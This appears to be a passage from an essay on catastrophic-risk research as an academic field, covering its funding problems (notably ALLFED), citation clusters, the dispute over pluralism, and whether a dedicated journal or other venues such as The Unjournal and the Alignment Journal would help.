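Students run into difficulty after the master's course, because doctorates normally belong to a discipline. A graduate who wants one has to persuade a philosopher, a geographer or a computer scientist to supervise it, and then satisfy examiners from that discipline. A graduate whose doctorate covers several kinds of catastrophe may face the hiring penalty that Zheng and colleagues measured. One who studies a single danger closely probably has a better chance of a post, but may become a specialist in a field such as volcanology, with only a secondary interest in extinction.

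### Money

Short contracts and scarce jobs would hold back existential and global catastrophic risk researchers even if the field had an excellent journal. *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK* reports a survey of early-career researchers in which half had experienced a lack of jobs in a very competitive system, half had experienced a lack of suitable funding, and 45% had worked on short contracts. Respondents considered finding a suitable journal one of the least widespread problems. However, coastal scientists have specialist journals, so the survey cannot show how they would feel without them.

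The best-documented case within the field is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, or ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, a severe pandemic or the loss of infrastructure. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, its co-founder Denkenberger asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for $800,000 over the course of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's money for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned it would get far less than expected because the fund was shifting priorities towards AI safety. Without new donors, ALLFED would have to cut half its budget and much of its team.

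ALLFED submitted 16 academic papers in 2024, equal to about a tenth of the roughly 150 documents the field produces in a year, though some may not have been accepted and others may not use the field's terms. It also advised governments, including Britain's and Argentina's. If publishing protected an organisation's income, ALLFED's should have been among the safest in the field.

One reader gave about $6,000 to ALLFED's appeal for about $800,000 and asked why Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was not funding the work. ALLFED replied that several Open Philanthropy teams had considered the appeal and found no fit, and that Open Philanthropy had never given it a grant.

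Denkenberger was asking for money and naturally made a strong case for the work, but conceded that AI safety should receive more in total than food resilience. Denkenberger argued that an extra dollar would do about as much good in either field, because the yearly sum ALLFED needed was less than 1% of what the effective altruism community spends on AI safety.

In a July 2025 comment on the forum summary of a review by Jehn and colleagues, Florian Jehn wrote that the published review felt "a bit like a requiem to the field". Every researcher outside AI whom Jehn had talked to in the previous year or so was worried about the field's future, because much of the money now went to AI. Jehn urged Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to put more into other risks again. Otherwise, Jehn warned, most organisations working on those risks might be gone in five years, even if AI had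 not proved catastrophic by then.

This is the closest thing to testimony about careers from inside the field, but it is a second-hand summary of private conversations. Jehn also had a connection to ALLFED, since Denkenberger had commented on drafts of the review. The review had a grant from Open Philanthropy, so some money for work on the whole field remained. It is unclear how far the funders have changed course since then.

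AI is a useful test of the two explanations. Alignment researchers have published mostly outside ordinary academic channels, yet funding has moved towards them. Donors evidently did not need a journal to persuade them. They had decided that AI was the more urgent danger, and favourable peer review of a paper on emergency food would not have shown otherwise.

A lack of funding and a lack of journals probably limit different careers. A research post at a charity or grant-funded centre lasts only while a donor stays interested, and a journal would do little to change that. For a permanent post in a university department, an article in a journal the hiring committee respects may be decisive, though a new journal would take years to earn that respect. Researchers who move from the first kind of post to the second face both limits, because they spend their funded years writing reports and broad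 papers and then compete with specialists for jobs.

A journal could still help indirectly by making the field less dependent on a few donors. National research councils fund every discipline, but their panels need people who can judge the work. A lack of such people may partly explain the low success rates that Bromham and colleagues found for interdisciplinary proposals. The editors and referees of a catastrophic-risk journal would give councils a public list of qualified reviewers. Even so, most applicants to the Australian programme failed, whatever their subject, and a group in ALLFED's position needed money within months.

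## Whether the research community holds together

If money keeps moving towards AI, people who study other catastrophes will have less reason to stay in the same community as AI researchers. Citations give a rough idea of how close the groups are now, because people who work on the same problems tend to cite the same works. Citations don't show whether researchers agree about what the field is for, which they have argued about in public since 2021.

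### What the citation map shows

Jehn and colleagues sorted documents into ten clusters and compared how many references the clusters share. All ten overlap, though sometimes only slightly. The two largest overlaps connect Foundations, the cluster of general and philosophical works, to climate change and to AI. Food security also shares many references with Foundations, because the early general works directly inspired that research. The other six clusters each overlap most with a cluster other than Foundations.

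Most subjects do link back to the founding texts, probably by citing their definitions, which is a weak tie. For example, a paper on vaccine supply could take its definition of existential risk from Bostrom and everything else from epidemiology. The map would still link it to the founding texts, though its author may never read another paper from the field. Jehn and colleagues found that researchers in many subjects mention catastrophic risk as a discussion point without making it their main concern, with food security as the exception.

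The climate change cluster has the most even links to the others, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that it connects catastrophic-risk research with wider work on global threats. Climate researchers have strong journals of their own, so some of the field's unity seems to come from a subject that did not need journals or conferences dedicated to catastrophic risk.

The overlaps are hard to interpret because they appear to be totals over all pairs of documents, which tends to make them larger for larger clusters. Two clusters of 200 documents form 40,000 pairs and two clusters of 50 form 2,500, so the first overlap would be sixteen times as large even if the average pair were equally similar in both cases. AI and climate change are the two largest clusters, so their prominence may partly reflect their size.

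Some overlap was almost certain anyway, because the map left out documents that shared no references with the main group. These included a large group of criticisms of the field, such as *Democratising Risk* by Cremer and Kemp (2021). That paper cites Bostrom, Ord and the Cambridge bibliography, so it was most likely left out because its reference list in OpenAlex is missing or faulty. Such errors make the field look more cut off from its critics than it is.

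Jehn and colleagues give no overlap figures for another field, so readers cannot tell whether theirs are low for a subject of this size. One referee suggested discussing sub-fields that had grown into established disciplines. The published article takes lessons from climate science and disaster risk reduction but does not trace how either field formed.

### Who writes the papers

A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in two clusters, Foundations and food security. Seth Baum dominates Foundations. Many of the field's most prolific authors work on food security, including ALLFED's David Denkenberger. He and Baum have published more than anyone else in the field. Most of the leading authors belong to ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or CSER, or belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, which has closed.

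This concentration can make a cluster look more united than it is. Someone who writes ten papers on emergency food will cite many of the same sources in each, so the map will show a dense group of documents even if few other people take part. Concentration also makes a cluster fragile, as when ALLFED's funding shortfall threatened the jobs of people who wrote a large part of one cluster. The other eight clusters have more authors per document. Many of those authors presumably use the field's terms once or twice and then return to their own subjects.

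About 75% of the field's authors are men, according to a program that guesses gender from first names. The share is around 85% in food security, and Foundations, AI and risk management are heavily male too. Only pandemics and biotechnology are close to evenly split. Jehn and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the field's origins in philosophy and some sciences, along with biased professional networks and unequal opportunities.

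None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Ten people picked at random would all be men about 6% of the time if the group were 75% male, and about 20% of the time if it were 85% male. Many of the ten work on food security, so the list is only a little more male than one would expect from the clusters it draws on, and is weak evidence of an extra barrier to women at the top.

The gender ratio is relevant to recruitment. Jehn and colleagues argue that a more diverse field is more inviting to others, and the two clusters with the most balanced gender ratios are close to public health and biology, which researchers in the field would like to draw on more. The ratio does not measure coherence, and a group of similar people may even find it easier to agree.

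### The dispute over who sets the agenda

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field's dominant outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, depends on values that few people hold: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

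They point out that under Bostrom's original definition, a world that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential disaster.

Cremer and Kemp counted citations in May 2021 to show that this outlook dominates. Two of Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 between them, while one of the few alternatives, the 2018 typology of vulnerabilities by Liu, Lauta and Maas, had 24. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect. Its main flaw is that Bostrom's papers had been out for a combined 27 years and the typology for only three. Bostrom's papers therefore averaged about 39 citations each per year, against 8 for the typology. That gap of about fivefold is still large, but much smaller than the fortyfold gap in the raw totals.

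Cremer and Kemp also object that influence is concentrated in a few places and people. Most of the research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires supply much of the money and sometimes sit on advisory boards. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in the technical sense that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce its members, yet they influence decisions that affect everyone. As evidence of this influence, they cite a report by the UN Secretary-General that refers to existential risk, and a reference to Ord by Boris Johnson when he was British prime minister.

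Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of good futures, which would make it easier for the field to hold together. A climate modeller and a transhumanist could then work on nuclear winter without agreeing about posthumanity. Cremer and Kemp accept that the separation cannot be complete, because anyone who recommends a way of reducing risk has to decide which sacrifices are worth making. They also want a wider range of researchers, and citizens' assemblies to vet policy proposals.

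Cremer and Kemp's paper drew more than 300 comments online. They reported that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication for fear of offending donors. Several grant-makers replied publicly that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and one offered to pay for more of it. These assurances suggest that the fear was exaggerated, at least for those funders, but people who had already kept quiet would not show up in the comments.

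Other readers complained that the paper covered too much and often gave a citation where it needed an argument. They also thought it unfair to Bostrom, whose essay on mass surveillance asks what would follow *if* new technology made the ruin of civilisation very likely. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, so what mattered was how readers would take it. Both sides have a point about Bostrom, but the complaint about breadth seems right. The paper covers definitions, expected value, technological determinism, emergency powers and democracy in under thirty pages, and a journal editor would probably have asked for a narrower one.

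### Questions and a statement

A gentler piece of self-examination came from CSER and its associates the following year. Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, described the field as "interdisciplinary and idiosyncratic" and at a crossroads. They asked:

1. how scholars can choose which risks to prioritise;
2. why extreme technological risks should come before other global problems, and what the downsides of the field might be;
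3. what approaches there are to studying and managing these risks;
4. how the field can pursue a coherent scientific approach;
5. how it should try to have an impact;
6. how diverse it is, and how more diversity would help;
7. how its members can best reflect on these questions and communicate about them.

Sundaram and colleagues looked at why different people might answer differently, rather than giving definitive answers. The response was mild. Jehn and colleagues cite the paper as a list of issues that the field must resolve to achieve its potential, which is a stronger reading than the paper's description of itself supports. The same three authors returned to seven questions in a 2024 book chapter, *From Evaluation to Action* (Sundaram, Maas and Beard). Their earlier paper does at least show that people at one of the main institutes did not regard the field's scientific approach as settled.

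In May 2023 the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER held a four-day workshop on pluralism, the idea that a field should contain many methods and outlooks. Eighteen participants and supporters then signed *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023). The signatories disagree about methods, what counts as evidence, ethics and politics, among other things, but think they have enough in common to belong to one community. They mainly argue that evidence on existential risk is so sparse that several starting assumptions are equally reasonable, so researchers should spread their work across them instead of settling on one. They add that disagreement can produce ideas nobody would have reached alone, and that a broad coalition has more political force.

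The signatories admit that their approach would probably bring more conflict than at present, some loss of unity, and slower agreement on priorities. They want the power to support research to be spread across the community rather than left to "a few actors and funders". They ask for more thought about the role of different publishing outlets, including peer-reviewed ones, but do not call for a journal.

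Half of the eighteen listed a British university as their affiliation, seven of them Oxford or Cambridge. This illustrates how hard the change they want would be, though it does not count against their argument.

Online, one reader asked the signatories which approaches they considered neglected and which should stay neglected. Another suspected that "diversity" meant more left-wing environmentalism, since nobody was inviting supporters of Donald Trump. A third, familiar with CSER's internal discussions, wrote that much of the centre did not share the critical outlook outsiders associated with it, and that louder groups tend to crowd out quieter ones. A defender of the statement replied that it was meant to promote mutual understanding, that the workshop had done this well, and that spreading the money more widely would help the quieter groups.

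The request for specifics was reasonable. The statement lists science and technology studies, peace studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology among the neglected disciplines, but it gives no test for deciding when to leave an approach out, which journal editors would have to do.

### Whether the missing journal is to blame

Scattered publication makes research harder to find, but this does not establish that the lack of a dedicated venue weakens the community. The community may instead lack a venue because it is too divided to agree on a journal or fill one. The field's spread across disciplines could also cause both the division and the lack of a venue.

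The food security cluster shows that a group can cohere without its own journal. Neither *Futures* nor *AI & Society* features in it, yet Jehn and colleagues single it out as a successful case of integration, which uses insights from several domains to address food problems. A single organisation, shared founding texts and a well-defined practical problem seem to have held it together. One cluster dominated by a few authors is a crude test, however, and cannot settle whether leading journals hold groups together.

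The pluralism dispute also did not arise from a lack of contact between the two sides. Cremer worked at the institute that Bostrom had founded, and she and her co-author had studied the works they criticised. The two sides disagreed about values and the influence of money, and they lacked an editor whom both trusted. Cremer and her co-author thanked almost two dozen reviewers, many of whom they had recruited themselves, and released their critique as a working paper. The Cambridge anthology reprinted it in 2024. A respected journal might have published a shorter version with an invited reply, though it might also have rejected the paper.

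In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) offer a sociological theory of how groups like this one succeed. They study organised efforts to change what a field studies, or how, against resistance from people with a stake in existing practice. A movement, they propose, is more likely to succeed if prominent scholars are dissatisfied with current thinking; if it has access to money, jobs, prestige and other resources; if it has places where members can stay in contact with possible recruits; and if its members present their ideas in ways that address the concerns of people already in the field. Muehlhauser (2014) summarises these conditions in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*.

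Catastrophic-risk research has had fairly strong support from scientists who were already eminent, including the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicists who warned about nuclear weapons. It has had money, though from few sources, and good meeting places for those who live near them. Its language has had a mixed reception. The term "global catastrophic biological risk" suited people in biosecurity, while talk of posthuman potential has put off many scholars of disasters and politics.

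A journal would mainly help with prestige, one of the resources in the second condition. It could also help with the fourth by showing outsiders the range of the work. It would do little for the third, because reading a journal doesn't provide the sustained contact that a workshop or a master's course does. On this theory, institutes and conferences should do more than a journal to build the community.

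Muehlhauser describes the four conditions as a starting point rather than the result of a comprehensive analysis. In the interview, Frickel said the theory was "still under development" and asked for studies that compare movements systematically, since researchers can learn little about movements in general from individual cases. The theory is also more about whether movements succeed than whether they stay united. A movement may win jobs and attention while its members still disagree, as catastrophic-risk research roughly did between 2005 and 2022.

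### How other fields got their journals

Conservation biology, the science of protecting species and ecosystems from human damage, is the closest comparison because it also brought several disciplines together to prevent a loss. *The History and Distinctions of Conservation Biology* traces the field to a conference that led to a 1980 book edited by the biologists Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox. The book became a foundational statement of the field's identity.

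A second conference met in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in May 1985, and two committees there discussed whether the field needed a society and a journal. Participants approved the society by acclamation on 8 May, according to a note by Soulé reproduced in the Society for Conservation Biology's *History of the Society*. In the same year, Soulé's *What is Conservation Biology?* set out the fundamental propositions of the new discipline in *BioScience*, an existing journal widely read by biologists.

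The society's journal, *Conservation Biology*, appeared in May 1987 with 25 papers from the Ann Arbor conference. The first annual meeting followed a month later. The founders had a textbook, a statement of principles, two conferences and a society before they had a journal.

Risk analysis took the opposite route. According to *Interdisciplinary Vision* (Thompson, Deisler and Schwing, 2005), Robert Cumming saw in early 1979 that people who studied risk needed a dedicated journal, and he found similar interest among colleagues in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. The Society for Risk Analysis (2020) says a steering group met in Washington that October and decided to create a society so that the journal would have an owner and scientists would control its editorial policy. The society was legally established in August 1980, and the first issue of *Risk Analysis* followed in March 1981.

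Members of the Society for Risk Analysis took much longer to agree on what they were doing. They adopted a vision statement unanimously in 1993, after three years of debate and numerous drafts. Even then they defined their subject by listing its parts, and they may have reached agreement because the list left nobody out. The parts were assessing, characterising, communicating and managing risk, and making policy about it, at every level from the individual to the globe.

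| Step | Conservation biology | Risk analysis | Catastrophic-risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text or proposal | 1980 book | 1979 proposal for a journal | 2002 paper |
| Society | 1985 | 1980 | None known |
| First issue of a journal | 1987 | 1981 | None for the whole field |
| Statement of purpose | 1985, by a founder | 1993, by members' vote | Still in dispute |

Futures studies also got its journal early. *Futures* began in 1968, five years before the field's international association, the World Futures Studies Federation. More than half a century later, the journal's scope is still very broad, so an early journal evidently does not force a field to narrow its subject.

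Conservation biologists agreed on their purpose first, risk analysts had their journal first, and both fields lasted, so these histories do not support a simple rule about which should come first. In both fields, researchers had shown real demand before the first issue, and a society owned the journal or was formed to own it. Because both fields succeeded, fields that started a journal and then faded would be a better test of whether a journal brings a community together. Frickel and Gross drew on failed movements as well as successful ones for a similar reason.

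On timing, catastrophic-risk research looks more like conservation biology. It has had founding texts, general conferences and special issues for years, and the 2018 issue of *Futures* alone had fourteen articles, more than half as many as the first issue of *Conservation Biology*. But it lacks a shared purpose as clear as conservation biology's. *A mission-driven discipline* (Meine, Soulé and Noss, 2006) describes conservation biology as drawing established disciplines together around one goal, the protection of biological diversity. Soulé treated ethical norms as part of the science, which he could do because the founders broadly shared them. Catastrophic-risk researchers agree that human extinction would be terrible, but disagree about why and about which other futures count as disasters.

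### What one journal could do to the disagreements

A single journal could settle some of these disputes badly, by excluding one side. Its editors would have to decide what is in scope, and any decision would favour somebody's definition. A famine that killed 400 million people, about 5% of humanity, would count as a global catastrophe under the 2008 threshold but not under the 2016 one, so whether a study of it was in scope would depend on which threshold the editors used. An essay on permanent technological stagnation would be central under Bostrom's definition and irrelevant under one that requires mass death. After a few years of rejections, authors would learn which definition to use, and new readers would take it for the field's agreed view.

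This worry is more serious because a new journal would probably recruit its editors from the few institutions that employ the most prolific authors. In food security, where a small group writes most of the papers, an editor would struggle to find a knowledgeable referee who had not worked with the author.

Publishing in many places keeps any one group from setting the standards for the whole field. A philosopher can defend longtermism in an ethics journal while a disaster scholar attacks its methods in a disaster journal, and neither needs the other's approval. If Futerman and colleagues are right that there isn't yet enough evidence to choose between approaches, continuing to use several is worth some inconvenience. A journal founded in 2010 might have adopted the standards of the philosophers who then dominated the field, making it harder for the third wave that Beard and Torres describe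 to bring in other methods.

Researchers who publish in different journals can ignore one another. Futerman and colleagues ask for active engagement across the community, not only for researchers to "respect each other at a distance". A critic of longtermism who publishes in a disaster journal may never get an answer from longtermists. Donors already act as gatekeepers when they choose projects, as do institutes when they choose staff and speakers. The editors of a dedicated journal would at least have to publish its scope, put their names to it and tell authors why they had refused a paper.

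Who owns a journal matters more here than how many journals there are. The steering group for *Risk Analysis* wanted a society partly to control editorial policy, and the society's members elected its officers from the first business meeting. A journal that belonged to one institute or depended on one donor would have no such check. Catastrophic-risk research apparently has no membership society, and a society whose members were mostly in Britain and the United States might elect much the same editors as an institute would appoint.

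Sridhar (2021) notes in *Revisiting Soule 1985* that many journals now cover conservation biology and that thousands of people worldwide call themselves conservation biologists. A group that dislikes one journal's definitions can publish in another. Catastrophic-risk research probably produces too few papers to support a second general journal, so the first one's editors would have no direct rival for a long time.

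## Attempts to create a dedicated venue

A general journal for the field would need good papers before its editors could set standards, but a new journal has little to offer the people who write them. Those authors want prestige, which a journal gains by publishing work like theirs, so they have a reason to wait until the journal is established.

A new journal is hard to establish gradually because its value to each author depends on how many others publish there. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 researchers can each send a paper either to an established journal, where it adds 10 points to the author's career, or to a new one, where it adds 2 points plus 0.2 for every colleague who publishes there. If ten colleagues have moved, the next author gets 4 points from the new journal, 6 fewer than from the established one. If 60 have moved, the next author gets 14 points, 4 more than from the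 established one. Early movers therefore have a reason to go back until 40 colleagues have moved, after which the remaining researchers have a reason to follow.

A founder can lower the tipping point. Famous editors and thorough reviews might raise a paper's starting value from 2 points to 6, so that only 20 authors would have to move. The founder can also recruit people who don't much need the points, such as tenured professors and staff at AI companies, or let authors publish the same paper in the established journal as well.

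### Forum or journal

The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, which launched in 2018, wanted to coordinate many researchers from organisations with very different approaches. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the site quotes their explanation that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum now allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

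Authors lose almost no prestige by posting on a forum, since they can still publish the work in a journal later. The founders were right about speed, but their claim to comprehensiveness is more doubtful. The managing editors of the Alignment Journal, an AI alignment journal that opened in autumn 2026, write that online research often lacks deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. They have a rival venue to promote, but their complaint fits the discussion under Jehn's forum summary, where the argument about nuclear extinction runs to only a few lines.

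Members of the effective altruism community have also proposed an open-access journal of AI safety and a journal of cause prioritisation, which compares the world's problems to find where extra effort would do the most good. Neither seems to have published an issue. The cause-prioritisation journal would have been harder to establish because it would have relied on philosophers and economists, whose departments care a lot about where they publish. Many AI safety researchers work for companies and charities that don't judge them by their journal articles. But those in academia build careers on papers at a few large computer science conferences, and a new journal would have to compete with these.

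In *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, Shimi (2021) argued that research published only on a preprint server or the Alignment Forum rarely gets deep feedback, and that the Forum is not especially open to new ideas. A reader with a few physics publications doubted that a journal would do better. The reader said that referees had made only one useful comment, about a typo in an equation, and had otherwise protected the journal's status, but acknowledged that physicists might just be bad at peer review.

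One physicist's experience is weak evidence, but the objection is a good one. A new journal can pay careful readers from its first day, although it gains status only once enough authors have moved to it. It can therefore promise feedback more realistically than status, but authors who want only feedback can get it without a journal.

### Paid evaluation without a journal

The Unjournal is a nonprofit that arranges reviews of research without publishing a journal. Its team looks for research that is already public, pays reviewers to assess it and give ratings that readers can compare across papers, and posts the reviews online. The research can be in any format, on any open platform that gives it a time-stamped DOI.

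Authors can still send a paper to a journal after The Unjournal reviews it. In the invented example, they keep their 10 points and get a review as well, so adoption doesn't depend on reaching a tipping point. They do risk public criticism, though, and few people want to be the first in their department to invite it. The Unjournal therefore gives early participants prizes and recognition, hoping to replace "fear of standing out" with "fear of missing out".

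The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation* lists catastrophic risks and AI governance among its subjects, alongside global health, animal welfare and climate policy. The work it covers uses the methods of economics, quantitative social science and forecasting. An estimate of the benefits of food stockpiles in a nuclear winter would therefore fit well, but a climate model of the soot or an essay on why extinction is bad probably would not.

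Ratings also have a prestige problem, because an Unjournal evaluation on a CV means nothing to a hiring committee that has never heard of The Unjournal. The Unjournal's team says it can be patient, because its reviews are useful to authors and policymakers in the meantime. A journal with few papers does not have this advantage. However, the team depends on outside funders and says only that it might consider charging for evaluations later.

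### The options and doubts of Jehn and colleagues

Jehn and colleagues suggest addressing the lack of dedicated outlets with more conferences outside Britain and the United States, a diamond open-access journal (free for both readers and authors), a curated collection of preprints, and wider use of services that review preprints, including The Unjournal. They thank David Reinstein, who founded The Unjournal, for comments on drafts.

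Conferences are least affected by the prestige problem, because people who attend an unknown conference still meet one another and can later submit the same work to a journal. Jehn and colleagues also want regular workshops that bring clusters together, particularly technical clusters such as AI and policy-oriented ones such as governance. Such a workshop can run without an established reputation if a few dozen people are willing to take part.

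For the journal, they point to the Peer Community Journal, which publishes papers that groups of researchers have already reviewed as preprints. Using it would save the field from having to build its own publishing system. Publishing there is also free, which matters for a field that wants authors from poorer countries. Herzog (2026) writes in *Academic publishing as a public good* that commercial publishers rarely charge authors less than $1,000 for open access. Some universities have deals that cover the fee, but the money for a given publisher can run out by October.

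Jehn and colleagues have two doubts about their own proposal: the field is small, and authors build connections by publishing in other fields' journals.

Herzog, who co-edited an interdisciplinary journal until this summer, speculates that small fields with clear boundaries have less trouble directing readers' attention. She thinks this may be why astrophysicists and linguists were early to share their papers openly. Catastrophic-risk research is small, but TERRA showed how unclear its boundaries are. Its readers may need an editor's help in choosing what to read, even when there is not much of it. The stronger worry about the field's size is whether it produces enough papers for a dedicated venue.

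The concern that a dedicated journal would weaken connections with other fields is harder to answer. A volcanologist who publishes in a general catastrophe journal reaches people who already worry about catastrophe but loses other volcanologists as readers. This loss is large only for papers that would fit well in another field's journals. A paper comparing the odds of recovery after a pandemic with those after a nuclear war loses very little by leaving a discipline whose researchers did not want it. A modest journal for comparisons, definitions and syntheses would take few papers away from other fields, though for the same reason it would stay small.

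### Preprints and arXiv's 2025 rule

Authors give up nothing by adding a preprint to a curated collection, so the collection needs no prestige at the start. The difficulty is where to host the preprints. Jehn and colleagues mention arXiv, the largest preprint repository in physics, mathematics and computer science. In October 2025, three months after their review came out, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review generally does not count. The section's moderators were struggling with the number of such papers, many of them written quickly with language models.

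The rule affects research on AI, the field's largest subject, because many documents on it are classifications of risks, literature reviews and arguments for or against worrying. Researchers cannot post a review of AI risk in the computer science section until a journal or conference has accepted it, by which time a preprint has lost its main advantage. They can still post experimental results or theorems about AI immediately.

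The rule does not cover climate physics, and philosophers and social scientists have their own repositories, PhilPapers and SSRN. A curator could therefore keep a list of links to papers wherever they are hosted, instead of asking arXiv for a section. This would cost little and exclude nobody, but someone would have to keep updating the list, as CSER once did with TERRA.

### Why the Alignment Journal is not a conference

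The Alignment Journal is the only one of these proposed journals to have started taking submissions. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, criticize every existing outlet for alignment research. They say that traditional journals are slow and their editors often don't know the alignment literature, and that machine-learning conferences reward short-term gains in what AI can do over an understanding of how it works. They also say that workshops are expensive to attend and don't provide a formal publication, and that forums are fast but uneven in quality.

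Riedel and MacKinlay chose a journal, although conferences dominate machine learning. A conference brings people together, lets organisers use submitting authors as reviewers, and has a deadline that makes everyone work faster. But Riedel and MacKinlay want to publish continuously, because an author who misses the only annual deadline on a topic has to wait a year. They also want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whom a pool of submitting authors would not include. They did not want the work of running an event, though a conference could come later, and they suspect that deadlines lead to sloppy reviews.

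Outside reviewers would matter even more to a general journal of catastrophic risk, so that part of the reasoning applies there too. But Riedel and MacKinlay also hope to bring together academic, company and independent researchers, and a journal without an event seems a weak way to do that, because people don't usually meet by publishing in the same journal.

### Reviewer abstracts

The Alignment Journal will publish each accepted paper with two abstracts, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer's abstract, which the editors now call a review summary, runs to perhaps three paragraphs. It describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading it. Riedel and MacKinlay argue that journals normally waste most of their reviewers' effort, because readers learn only that the paper was accepted.

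Reviewer abstracts were tried on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on the mathematics of alignment. One paper is about when an agent that follows a certain theory of rational choice would want to rewrite itself. In its reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann explained what the paper adds and warned that its theorems rest on strong assumptions. He also told readers hoping for new mathematics that the proofs might disappoint them, which few authors would write about their own work.

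Authors do not have to endorse the reviewer's abstract, but if they cannot persuade the reviewer or editor to change it, they can only withdraw the paper. The Alignment Journal's managing editors expected disputes over this at ODYSSEY but saw very few. The stakes may rise once publishing in the journal helps a researcher's career.

Such abstracts would be more useful in a field that spans many disciplines than in alignment. An ethicist reading a paper on soot in the stratosphere may not know which of its assumptions atmospheric scientists dispute, and a one-page abstract by one of those scientists would help a lot.

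### Paying reviewers

Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and often late. The Alignment Journal plans to pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Its starting formula gives $100 plus $20 for each page, excluding appendices, so the base fee for a 20-page paper is $500. The editor doubles the base fee for an excellent review, adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and adds $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

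| | Standard review in three weeks | Excellent review in two weeks, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base, $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Riedel and MacKinlay consider it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 on reviewing each paper. Two excellent reviews of a 20-page paper, both delivered two weeks early and one with the abstract, would cost $2,700. They say a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on reviewing would add 1.5% to 6%.

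The ODYSSEY trial was cheaper, at about $850 per paper. It paid $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 for the abstract, with an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond to authors after the conference. Editors may need to pay for the whole exchange and not only the first report, or reviewers may have been prompt at first because of the conference date.

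ODYSSEY is weak evidence for paying reviewers. When its organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments, and the trial had no comparison group of unpaid reviewers. It does show that a small conference can recruit reviewers on these terms and get usable abstracts from them.

The Alignment Journal's managing editors, Riedel and MacKinlay, acknowledge most of the problems that paying reviewers can cause. Reviewers may resent an editor's verdict on their work, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may be generous to friends. Outsiders may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, which would hurt a new journal when it needs to earn respect. Some of the best reviewers cannot take the money, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and many foreign graduate students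 in the United States. They can have it donated to charity instead, which Riedel and MacKinlay admit is a much weaker incentive. The editors are prepared to drop payments if the scheme does not work as intended.

### Borrowed prestige

The Alignment Journal has recruited prominent researchers to compensate for its lack of a track record. Its eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, who works at both Stanford and Google DeepMind. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the technique of training AI models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician on OpenAI's safety team who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

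The advisers' names should make an early paper in the journal more valuable, particularly for mathematicians. But the advisers do not normally handle manuscripts, and a hiring committee will eventually look at what the journal has published. The Alignment Journal also plans awards, such as a paper of the year, so that editors can accept a fair number of papers and still single out the best.

The journal is archival, which makes recruitment harder because authors cannot publish the same paper in another journal or conference. Riedel and MacKinlay recognised that this might put off researchers who are wary of a new title, but judged that people respect archival publications more. Authors can still submit a substantial expansion of a conference or workshop paper. The editors also announce each paper once it has passed an initial check, so anyone can later work out that a paper which never appeared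 was rejected or withdrawn. Authors therefore risk a public failure for an uncertain reward, though some successful machine-learning conferences already make rejections public.

The journal's senior editors decide what to publish and who joins or leaves their board. An adviser can serve as an ombudsman for complaints about them. The journal has no voting members, unlike the society that owns *Risk Analysis*. For now it belongs to Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a fellowship for alignment researchers, but the managing editors expect the journal to become an independent nonprofit.

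The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose shift towards AI safety left ALLFED short of money, has added support, and the company NTT Research contributes in kind. A general catastrophe journal could not count on the same backers.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

The senior editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Examples include theorems, proofs that some guarantee is impossible, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors also welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain why they failed.

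The Alignment Journal's three main criteria are correctness, insight and value:

- Correctness covers proofs, methods and arguments, and requires authors to put serious caveats somewhere prominent, such as the abstract.
- A paper has insight if it advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score does not generally count.
- A paper has value if it is the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now.

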